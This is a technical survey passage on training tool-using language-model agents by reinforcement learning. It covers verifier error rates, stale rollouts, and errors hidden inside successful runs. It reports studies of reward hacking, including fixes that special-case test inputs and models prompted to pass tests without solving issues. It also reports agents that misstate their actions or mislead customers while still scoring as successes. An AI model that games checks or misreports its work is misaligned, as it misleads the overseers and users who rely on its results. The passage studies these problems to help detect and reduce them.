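These scores date from early 2025. Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists a best score of 91.2% from March 2026. The method behind that score is called "Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation". Judging by its name, it gives the agent notes on earlier attempts and may not retrain the model. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, an undated collection of public leaderboard results, the top agent is built on a 14-billion-parameter model and completes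 73% of 521 tasks. An agent built on the model that Chen and colleagues trained completes 55%.

AppWorld is still hard for small models without special training. In *ProCredit* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model completed 37% of the ordinary test tasks before training and 50% after imitating recorded attempts. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied LOOP, with one update per batch, to an 8-billion-parameter model, and none of the resulting models solved more than 1.6% of the hardest tasks.

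### Old rollouts and mismatched tokens

An agent trained only to imitate rollout A has had no examples of what happens after a wrong lookup. If it opens order 1024 by mistake in real use, a second mistake therefore becomes more likely. Training on its own attempts exposes the agent to the mistakes it actually makes and gives it a higher reward when it recovers from them. Its typical mistakes change as it improves, so the rollouts have to be recent.

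Strictly on-policy training is slow because, as *VenusRL* (2026) describes it, every rollout has to finish before the model can be updated. In *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took up 81.8% of the total training time for an 8-billion-parameter coding agent, even with four times as many GPUs generating rollouts as training on them. Developers save time by reusing rollouts and by letting generation continue while the model is being updated.

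Reusing rollouts worked in LOOP but made training collapse for Cheng and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has shown which difference was responsible. A developer who wants to reuse rollouts should test it on the model they plan to train.

In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the model and send them new versions. By the time the trainer uses a rollout, the model that produced it may be several versions old. Limits on this delay vary widely. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites a September 2026 report by Xiaomi with a limit of four versions, *Li²SAO* (2026) allows eight, and Raoof and colleagues allowed 16.

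*MintAct* (2026) reports that training on old rollouts diverges fastest when updates lower the probability of below-average attempts, so its method limits those updates. This may be because a token's log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. The same asymmetry may also explain why filtering tolerates old rollouts so well, since filtering never trains the model to make an attempt less likely.

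Delay can also bias the sample of attempts used for training. Short rollouts finish first, so a trainer that takes rollouts in order of arrival starts with too many short ones, and the model may learn a false connection between length and reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a sampling method that corrects for this. Its system also records which version of the model wrote each token, because a long rollout can contain tokens from several versions. Discarding a whole rollout because of one old token would waste the work, so the system checks what share of the tokens is recent enough.

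Even with no delay, generation and training can assign different probabilities to the same token with identical model weights, because they usually run on different software, as *Arctic-SWE* notes. The ratio $r_t$ then differs from 1 before any update. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having the training software recompute the old probabilities.

Storing a rollout as text can also cause a mismatch. Models read and write numbered tokens, and the same word can often be split into tokens in more than one way. When the stored text is split again for training, "refund" might become "ref" and "und" even if the agent generated it as different tokens. The update would then adjust the probabilities of tokens that the agent never chose. The system in *Li²SAO* prevents this by saving the exact token numbers, their probabilities and the mask at every turn.

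In models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", a tiny numerical difference can also send a token to different experts during training than during generation. Cheng and colleagues recorded the choice of experts during generation and reused it in training, which improved stability and the final score.

They also found that too much imitation training before reinforcement learning makes the mismatch worse. They started reinforcement learning from three checkpoints (saved versions of the model), taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the imitation data. Only the 8-pass checkpoint trained stably. The 16-pass checkpoint started with a higher score than the 8-pass one, but the mismatch between its generation and training probabilities was about five times larger, and it collapsed during training.

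### Training at large scale

Companies now train very large models on the models' own attempts. In November 2026 the American company Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), asynchronous reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million rollouts, compared with roughly 20,000 in the LOOP run. The tasks included software engineering, command-line work, web search, general tool use, mathematics and science. Beam's scores kept rising as Reflection used more computing power on this stage, with no sign of levelling off.

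The reports on Beam, Solar Open 2 and the Shanghai laboratory's agent all describe the same final step, on-policy distillation, which combines separately trained specialist models into one student model. The student makes its own attempts, and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each next token. The student still learns from its own mistakes, but it gets a signal from the specialists at every token instead of one verdict at the end of the attempt.

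In large systems, some attempts also fail because a sandbox crashed. Solar Open 2's developers removed these attempts and then repaired the group, since the advantage of every other attempt depends on the group's average. Raoof and colleagues excluded attempts that failed because of temporary infrastructure faults, but they gave a reward of zero when the agent ran out of time or memory, because its own actions could have caused that.

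### The same training, opposite habits

The tasks also affect what an agent learns from its own attempts. In the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model separately on each of eight task sources, with other settings fixed. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, and each attempt received a reward of 1 or 0. Average scores on the three test sets ranged from 14.1% to 21.7% across sources, while near-identical runs on one source differed by only about 2 points.

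The best scores came from short programming puzzles, each solved by a single Python function and checked with automatically generated unit tests. Raoof and colleagues compared these puzzles in detail with a set of freelance jobs that a language model had verified.

| Measure | Programming puzzles | Freelance jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per attempt | +32% | −11% |
| Tool calls per attempt | +31% | −8% |
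| Thinking tokens per attempt | +116% | −42% |
| Phrases of self-correction per attempt | +81% | −59% |
| Reward during training | 0.47, rising to 0.51, then falling to 0.14 | 0.54, rising to 0.73 |

The agent trained on puzzles learned to keep working on a problem, while the one trained on freelance jobs learned to finish sooner. GPT-5, acting as a judge, preferred the trained agent's attempt to the starting model's in 25 of 30 pairs for the puzzles and 22 of 30 for the freelance jobs. In one financial task, the starting model took 113 turns and the agent trained on freelance jobs took 12.

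Raoof and colleagues suggest that the puzzles rewarded extra effort because the agent solved about half of them and found it hard to improve further. The same incentive eventually led the agent to think for longer and longer, make fewer useful calls and run out of time in about 80% of its attempts. The published scores come from a checkpoint saved before training collapsed.

Some of the difference in habits shown in the table could come from the test tasks rather than the training. The same starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per attempt in the puzzle comparison and 19.7 times in the freelance-job comparison, so the test tasks must have differed. Raoof and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained agent on software issues and apparently tested the agent trained on freelance jobs on financial research.

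The puzzles still produced substantial gains. On 100 software issues, the agent solved 18 that the starting model had failed, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. Its success rate over all attempts rose from 19% to 33%, but the rate among finished attempts fell from 65% to 54%, because the agent now finished difficult attempts that used to run out of time. It also made more failing tool calls (8.8 per attempt, up from 5.9), mostly because it made more calls overall. The reward depended only on the final tests, so a failed call did not lower the reward unless it made the agent run out of time.

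## Wrong actions that leave the result unchanged

Comparing the whole database catches rollout E, in which the agent changed the customer's address without her asking. B and C still pass, because both leave the same records as A. A stricter comparison would not help, because the errors are in what the agent read and what it skipped, which the shop's database does not record.

### Harmless in itself, or only this time

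At least five kinds of error can leave a perfect final state.

| Error | Example at the shop | Why the check misses it | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or needless lookup | The agent opens order 1024 before order 1042 (rollout B) | Reading changes nothing | Only if the agent acts on the wrong record |
| Change later undone | The agent changes the customer's address, notices the mistake and restores the old one | The address is back as it was | If the warehouse prints a shipping label in between |
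| Required step skipped | The agent guesses what the refund policy allows (rollout C) | The guess was right | If the policy says something else |
| False statement | The agent promises the refund today, but the policy says five days | The check does not read the message | Already: the customer relies on it |
| Rule broken without trace | The agent reads a stranger's order to see how a similar refund went | Reading changes nothing | Already: it invades the stranger's privacy |

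The wrong lookup in rollout B wastes one call and can do no other harm as long as the agent notices the mistake before it acts. Rollout C was harmless only in that run, because the agent relied on a fact it had not checked.

Evaluators can tell whether a wrong action was harmless or just lucky by changing the fact the agent ignored while keeping the agent's behavior the same. If the shop gave refunds on this order only as store credit, the agent in C would send the money to the wrong place, while the agent in B would read the policy and issue store credit. A change that the agent later undoes fails the same test if someone else uses the record before the agent restores it.

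The false promise and the privacy breach harm people, but the check misses them because they don't change the records. Whether an action does harm also depends on how the tools work. Even B's lookup would do some harm if the service charged for each query or locked an order while someone had it open.

### How many successes contain an error

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 attempts by five models for *AgentProcessBench*. Two people independently marked each of the 8,509 steps in these attempts as correct, neutral or wrong, and they agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

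| Test | Wrong steps in successful attempts | Wrong steps in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | 14.0% | 64.6% |
| GAIA (research tasks) | 12.4% | 62.6% |
| BFCL (multi-turn tool use) | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Successful attempts on τ²-bench averaged 12.6 steps, so they contained about one wrong step each. The number of separate mistakes is lower, because after a mistake the annotators also marked as wrong any later steps that depended on it, until the agent corrected it.

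Two studies from March 2026 searched successful τ-bench runs for cases where the agent broke a rule or misled the customer. Both used language models to find the violations, so the accuracy of their figures depends on those models' judgment.

*Beyond Task Completion* tested three models on the retail and airline tasks, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5, as the judge, read each conversation with the rules and the expected solution. It checked whether the agent followed the rules, described them accurately, reported its own actions truthfully and reported the data from its tools truthfully. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. A successful attempt that failed any of these six conditions counted as a "corrupt success".

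| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Corrupt successes made up between 27% of all successes (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral on the airline tasks). Counting only clean successes reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on the retail tasks.

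Some of the errors would have caused real trouble. Kimi moved a passenger to the right flight but gave the departure time as 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the prices from its tools added up to $542. In another case, the test was at fault. GPT-5 refused a cancellation, as the rules required, and offered a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. If it had, the database would have differed from the target and the attempt would have failed.

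The researchers checked 150 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and confirmed 134 of them (89.3%). They also read all 131 airline successes that the judge had called corrupt and confirmed 124. These checks support the airline figures well, but they measure only how often the violations the judge reported were real, not how many it missed. They also give little information about severity, since a wrong departure time and an incomplete account of a fare rule count as equally disqualifying.

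*Willful Disobedience* found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-score attempts, but this result needs a more cautious reading. Its program, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from the agent's instructions and then judge each attempt against them. All 58 attempts came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentPex counted 723 violations across this model's failed and successful attempts, and 449 of them were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. GPT-4.1 did this 29 times and o4-mini never did. Excluding this one format violation would probably leave far fewer than 48 perfect-score attempts with violations.

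Other violations are harder to dismiss. Claude skipped a check on the result of its own changes 30 times, and 11 times it did arithmetic without the calculator the rules required. o4-mini was the only one of the three models to change an account without first verifying the customer's identity, which it did in seven cases.

Human reviewers checked only 15 of AgentPex's evaluations, all from telecom tasks, and found that all 13 reported violations were real. Those evaluations concerned rules about the content of messages. The review did not cover rules on the order of actions, under which AgentPex normally handles messages that combine text and a tool call. That rule doesn't need a judge, because a simple program can tell whether a message contains both.

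### What training does to a step that the check ignores

Training can still discourage an error that the check does not look for, provided that the error makes failure more likely. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts that contain a certain step, $p_1$ the pass rate of those rollouts, and $p_0$ the pass rate of the rest. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average leave-one-out advantage of a rollout with that step is

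$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{step}] = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{step}) - P(\text{pass}) = -(1-q)(p_0 - p_1).$$

The first equality holds because the other rollouts in the group are independent, so their rewards average $P(\text{pass})$ over many groups. If the step lowers the chance of passing, its average advantage is negative, in proportion to the drop. If the step doesn't change the chance of passing, $p_0 = p_1$ and the average advantage is zero.

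In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyze GRPO for mathematical reasoning. They prove that if sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, then in large groups of sampled answers sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one. They acknowledge that this condition can fail, in which case a bias that happens to produce right answers can survive or even grow.

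Filtering behaves similarly. Among the passing rollouts, the step's share is

$$q' = \frac{q\,p_1}{q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0},$$

which equals $q$ when the two pass rates are the same. A model that imitates those rollouts learns to take a harmless wrong step about as often as before.

Suppose the agent opens the wrong order first in a quarter of its rollouts, as in B. If it always notices the mistake, these rollouts pass as often as the others, so training neither encourages nor discourages the wrong lookup. If it sometimes cancels the wrong order, so that 72% of these rollouts pass compared with 80% of the others, the overall pass rate is 78%. Training then discourages the wrong lookup, but slowly, because its average advantage is only −0.06 and filtering reduces its share of the data only from 25% to 23%.

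Skipping the policy lookup, as in C, can produce the same averages in a different way. Suppose the agent skips it in a quarter of rollouts and then always refunds the card. The shop allows card refunds on nine-tenths of orders, and on these, rollouts pass 80% of the time with or without the lookup. On the remaining tenth, the shop allows only store credit, so every rollout that skipped the lookup fails. The average advantage of skipping is again −0.06, but it is −0.60 on the store-credit orders and zero on the rest.

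If the training tasks include no exceptional orders, nothing discourages the guess. A developer can discourage it by adding some, without checking the agent's path. This may be how Chen and colleagues' agent lost its habit of making assumptions in AppWorld.

### Where the average misleads

The formula gives an average over many groups, and a single group can differ widely from it. In the original four rollouts, the wrong lookup in B had an advantage of +0.33 because the only failure happened to be D. *InT* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning, that training on outcomes may strengthen steps that played no part in the solution. These chance effects should roughly cancel over time, but if they make a harmless habit more common, nothing corrects the increase.

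The factor $1-q$ also means that training needs rollouts that differ. If every rollout skips the policy lookup, there is no rollout with the lookup to compare against, so skipping it carries no disadvantage, however much harm it does. When every rollout passes, there is also no difference in reward to learn from. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics until it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time. Many of the correct answers still contained flawed reasoning, according to a judge model whose verdicts the researchers had checked on some of the hardest problems. The share with sound reasoning kept rising, but slowly.

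The formula also measures association, not causal effect. An agent retries a call mostly when something has gone wrong, so rollouts with retries pass less often than average even if the retry improved their chances. With unlimited data, training would correct this, because giving up at the same point would have an even lower advantage and retrying would become more likely by comparison. But real training uses only a few rollouts per task, and an update that makes one tool call less likely can affect others, because the same parameters produce them all.

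*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examined this problem in models that solve mathematics problems with the help of a code tool. In the training method it studied, the advantages add up to zero over all the turns in a group. They need not add up to zero over the tokens that form tool calls. For a group with both correct and incorrect attempts, the total credit on those tokens is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}).$$

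Here $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The terms $\bar{m}^{+}$ and $\bar{m}^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect attempts. If the average is higher in incorrect attempts, training discourages tool calls overall, including calls that worked but were followed by an unrelated mistake.

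The experiments found that models were more likely to call a tool again after a failed call, and that retries were more common in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. The training program also averaged over tokens, which gave long attempts more weight than short ones. This weighting alone turned the total credit on tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. During training, a 3-billion-parameter model first improved and then fell below a baseline that used no tools. It called the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

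The proposed remedy raises the advantages on tool-call tokens whenever their average is negative, compares attempts with and without tools on the same problem, and has the model practice successful calls from earlier attempts. Average accuracy on six reasoning tests was 4.6 points higher than with the standard method for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher for a 3-billion-parameter model. These gains come from all three changes together, so they do not show how much harm the negative advantages did by themselves.

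### Needless searches after an irrelevant label

The formula also treats each step as if the agent learned it separately, but a habit that is right in one situation can spread to another where it is wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Spurious Tool Use*.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a web search tool and a Python tool. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. In each training run, they attached one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The cue was either text that looked like a reference number from a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The reward depended only on the final answer.

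After training, the model attempted the same mathematics problems with and without the cue, so any difference in searches came from the cue. The table shows the search rate without and with the cue, on problems like those in training (DeepMath) and on simpler school problems (GSM8K).

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with necessity reward | GSM8K, with necessity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
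| Web-index number | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| "REFERENCE" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Models trained on the same questions without a cue changed their search rate by less than 2 points.

In the worst case, with the web-index number, accuracy on the school problems fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. Most of the extra searches therefore did no harm to the answer, and an outcome check would hardly have detected them. With the answer tags, the model made far fewer extra searches on the same problems, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, a drop too large for the searches alone to explain.

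During training, the cue appeared only on factual questions, where searching was right, so the reward strengthened the link between the cue and searching. The cue never appeared on a mathematics problem, so the agent had no chance to learn that it can appear when a search is needless.

Yang and colleagues then varied how reliably the answer-tag cue indicated a search task. The habit appeared when at least 80% of the training examples with the cue were search tasks. At 70% or below, it barely appeared, with increases of about 2 points at most.

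The effect did not appear for the Python tool. Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a code notebook, to the mathematics problems, but these cues caused little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. They attribute the difference to how much the agent learned. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. In their experiments, a false connection formed only for a tool that the agent had learned to use well.

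The effect also depended on the cue's meaning. When the researchers attached the programming cues to factual questions, which the agent did learn, needless searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. Search-related cues on mathematics problems produced no clear increase in needless Python calls.

The remedy was a reward for each decision to use a tool. A small judge model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question, the name of the tool and the input, and decided whether a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. Each unnecessary call cost half a point:

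$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5 \times (\text{unnecessary calls})$$

A correct answer after two needless calls therefore earned no reward. This removed the effect almost completely, as the table shows. With the cue present, accuracy on the school problems was 91.8% to 92.8%, higher than without the remedy.

These accuracy figures are for mathematics, where search was never useful, so they do not show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches. The judge's instructions count double-checking as unnecessary. Under the same rule, the shop's agent might learn not to look at an order again before cancelling it. The study also used a single model and one training run per condition, so the threshold between 70% and 80% could be different for another model or another run. The explanation from learning is based on a comparison of only two tools.

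### Why a harmless error may matter later

These errors matter mainly because they may be harmless only in the environment the agent trained in. An agent that skips the policy lookup will do well until the shop changes its policy. An agent that opens orders at random does no damage with a read-only tool, but it would if developers later gave it a tool that also marks each opened order as handled.

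The agent in rollout B notices its own mistake, but evidence from failed attempts suggests that some researchers are too optimistic in trusting agents to do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces 95 failures of multi-agent systems to the earliest error that led to each one. In the median case, that error came 18% of the way through the attempt, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the failures, something in the record contradicted the error before the attempt ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence.

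Claude annotated the records. As an outside check, the researchers compared 88 of them with human labels of the decisive mistake, and in 37 Claude had found an earlier origin. The sample also contains only failures, so it shows that a small, uncorrected early error can ruin an attempt, but not how often attempts succeed despite the same kind of error.

Training on filtered data can also pass on a bad tendency, even when every result in the data is good. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) used coding problems in which a model can cheat by writing special code to satisfy an incorrect test. They gave GPT-4o-mini instructions that encouraged cheating, generated ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. They then removed the instructions and trained models on the 146 answers that remained.

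GPT-4o cheated more often after this training, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had already cheated often, did so less. All the models cheated more after this training than after ordinary training, which left the instructions in place. The honest answers apparently still reflected the original instructions in part. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, although the final code did not cheat.

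The filter was fairly reliable. A judge model missed two or three cheating answers, which Azarbal found by hand and removed, and an earlier multiple-choice version that needed no judge gave the same result. But the experiment used deliberately bad instructions and trained the model by imitation, not with rewards. It also didn't include a run on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning passed on the tendency. The risk is simpler for rollout C, because the skipped lookup is part of the attempt that the filter keeps and the model learns to imitate.

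### Why penalizing every error can backfire

Agents often learn how a tool works by making mistakes with it. An agent might try to delete a contact by name, read in the error message that the tool needs an ID, look up the ID and try again. The first call was an error, but it changed nothing and gave the agent the information it needed.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measured how often agents complete a task after making an invalid call. Their checker is a program that replays each call and tests whether the software would accept it, so the figures don't depend on a judge. In one setting, Llama 4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan and completed 148 of 200 BFCL tasks, but it made at least one invalid call in 138 of those 148 successes. Filtering out every attempt with an invalid call would have left only 10 successes.

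That setting was the most extreme, and the same study shows that many of the errors were avoidable. When a second model call checked the plan before the agent acted, the share of attempts with no invalid call rose from 5% to 88%, and success rose from 74% to 79%. Checking the plan did not consistently help on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, possibly because a customer's replies can make any plan out of date. The experiment changed how the agents worked but did not retrain them, so it does not show what a penalty in training would do.

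Exploration is also hard to tell from error. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators a neutral label for reasonable steps that made little difference, such as a valid request that failed because of an outside fault. When they asked 20 language models to label the same steps, the models had trouble separating neutral steps from wrong ones and tended to mark too many steps as correct. A judge model that penalizes errors during training would therefore penalize some useful exploration and miss some real errors.

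A length penalty needs no judge, but it penalizes careful steps as well as wasted ones. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a model to gain administrator rights on Linux test systems, with and without a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. At the best checkpoints, the agent trained with the bonus succeeded within five rounds in 80% of runs, against 67% for an agent whose reward took account of cost instead, but the difference was gone by round 20. By the last checkpoint, success on scenarios kept out of training was 8 points lower with the bonus in both comparisons (75% against 83%, and 79% against 87%). With 100 runs per checkpoint, either gap alone could be chance. The best checkpoints with and without the bonus performed similarly, so a developer who stopped training there would have lost little by using the bonus.

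A more selective penalty may avoid the problem. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a judge separates new errors from the consequences of earlier ones, and missed corrections from successful ones. Training should then penalize only the decisions responsible for an error. The agent in B would lose some reward for opening the wrong order and gain some for noticing the mistake. The method had the highest score on five of six tool-use benchmarks, with both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model.

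Much of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different errors. The evidence for tolerating wrong actions comes mostly from rejected calls, retries and exploration, which resemble rollout B, while the strongest reasons for concern apply to unchecked guesses and automatic habits, which resemble rollout C. A developer can often tell which kind of error an agent makes by rerunning the task with one fact changed, such as a policy that allows only store credit. Yang and colleagues exposed the needless searches this way, keeping each mathematics problem fixed and changing only the cue.

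## How wrong verdicts affect training

The verifier was right to pass rollout B, in which the agent opens the wrong order and then recovers. But verifiers also give false passes and false fails, and training uses these verdicts in the same way as correct ones. The harm depends partly on how common the errors are, but more on whether the agent can learn to cause them.

### Estimating a verifier's error rates

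To estimate how often a verifier errs, a developer should sample passes and fails separately and review both samples with a stricter method than the verifier's. Such methods include replaying the attempt, running more tests, or having two people independently read the whole record. If the agent rarely passes, a single sample of all attempts would contain too few passes to estimate how often they are wrong.

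Suppose the shop's verifier has scored 1,000 rollouts, with 310 passes and 690 fails. Reviewers replay 100 of each and find that 23 of the passes are wrong and 9 of the fails are correct. Scaled up to all the rollouts, this gives:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 239 | 62 | 301 |
| Wrong attempts | 71 | 628 | 699 |

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong attempts that pass, 71 of 699, or about 10%. The false-fail rate is the share of correct attempts that fail, 62 of 301, or about 21%. The reviewers' percentages differ because they measured the share of sampled passes that were wrong (23%) and the share of sampled fails that were correct (9%).

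A hundred reviews per group still leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval is 16% to 32% for the share of passed attempts that were wrong, and 5% to 16% for the share of failed attempts that were correct. If one share varies over its interval while the other is held fixed, the false-pass rate could be from 7% to 14%, and the false-fail rate from 12% to 32%.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the half of this procedure that covers failures. They drew 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop software. Two language models read each run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently labeled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

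The benchmarks had wrongly scored 15.3% of the runs they marked as failures (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of these runs the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken, for example because a website required visitors to prove they were human. The share of wrongly scored runs ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 22% on WebArena, where text matching rejected acceptable answers.

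The interval accounts only for sampling error. The choice of reviewer affected the estimate about as much: on the 104 runs that everybody labeled, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one of the human groups marked 20.2% as wrong. Removing the screenshots also reduced the number of false fails the models found, from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

Dong and colleagues sampled no passes, so their figures can't be converted into a false-fail rate. If 10.7% of an agent's failed attempts were actually correct and all its passes were deserved, the false-fail rate would be 30% for an agent that passed 20% of its tasks, but 7% for one that passed 60%.

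### Wrong fixes that pass

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for the opposite error, where tests accept a fix that doesn't solve the issue. For each of 49 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the tests and the beginning of the reference fix, and was told to pass the tests without solving the issue. A second program ran each passing fix and the reference on the same inputs and compared the results. On 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference. The same happened on between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks.

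*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies, gives higher figures from an earlier version of the audit, 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% for R2E-Gym. That version counted 14 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as hackable, but on three of them the only "wrong" fix that passed was the reference fix, which the attacking model had reproduced. Rajan found this in November by checking the audit the same way the tests had been checked.

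These figures are shares of tasks that have a gap, and they depend heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found gaps in 57.8% of the same tasks on average, but in only 32.0% when it couldn't see the reference fix, which an agent in training normally can't. Some of the differences concerned behavior not described in the issue, so those fixes might be legitimate alternatives.

For training, it is more useful to know how many rewarded attempts were wrong. Rajan measured this in three public sets of attempts that had passed their tests.

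| Training set | Passing attempts checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Language models made all the final judgments. For SWE-smith, the figure could range from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on which reviews one counts. Most of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete repairs. Some of the wrong fixes in SWE-smith included special handling for the test's own inputs.

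One remedy is to have a model write more tests, but these are often wrong. The reference fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 model-written tests that ran to a clear result, because the tests had faults such as a wrong import or an assertion that reversed the documented behavior. Adding one of these tests to the check would make correct work fail. A judge model rated seven of eight tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan had much more success by keeping a test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

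### How much signal is left

Let $f_+$ be the false-pass rate, $f_-$ the false-fail rate, and $s$ the share of attempts that are truly correct. Assume for now that errors are random, so that whether an attempt is correct is the only thing that affects its chance of passing. A correct attempt passes with probability $1-f_-$ and a wrong one with probability $f_+$. The measured pass rate is therefore

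$$m = s(1-f_-) + (1-s)f_+ = f_+ + J s, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average leave-one-out advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] = (1-f_-) - m = J(1-s), \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = f_+ - m = -Js.$$

A perfect check has $J=1$, which gives $1-s$ and $-s$. Random errors multiply both values by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. As long as $J$ is positive, training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly.

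At $J=0$, correct and wrong attempts are equally likely to pass, so the average advantage is zero for both. Individual groups still produce updates because some attempts pass and others fail, but these updates don't favor correct attempts over wrong ones, and the model drifts. If $J$ is negative, training makes wrong attempts more common because they pass more often than correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same result for GRPO and tested it by flipping verdicts at random. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

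| False passes | False fails | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction, but $J$ alone doesn't determine the effect. In the two rows with $J=0.3$, false passes do more harm than false fails. A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When few attempts are correct, a check with 70% false passes gives mixed verdicts, so the standard deviation is more than twice as large as with 70% false fails, and the updates are correspondingly smaller.

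The theory also predicts that every positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy if training lasts long enough. The experiment could not test this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Rad and colleagues show that this penalty makes the final accuracy depend on $J$.

One well-known result seems to contradict the prediction for $J=0$. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have already been trained on the test questions, or the clipping of updates may have strengthened a useful behavior it already had. Either way, a gain on a familiar benchmark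 doesn't prove that the check was informative.

### What a filter keeps

Suppose the shop's check wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 20% of successful ones, so $J=0.7$. If the agent truly succeeds in 30% of its attempts, 24% of all attempts pass correctly and 7% pass wrongly. The measured pass rate is 31%, close to the true success rate, although 23% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The two errors nearly cancel in the pass rate only when the true success rate is near 30%.

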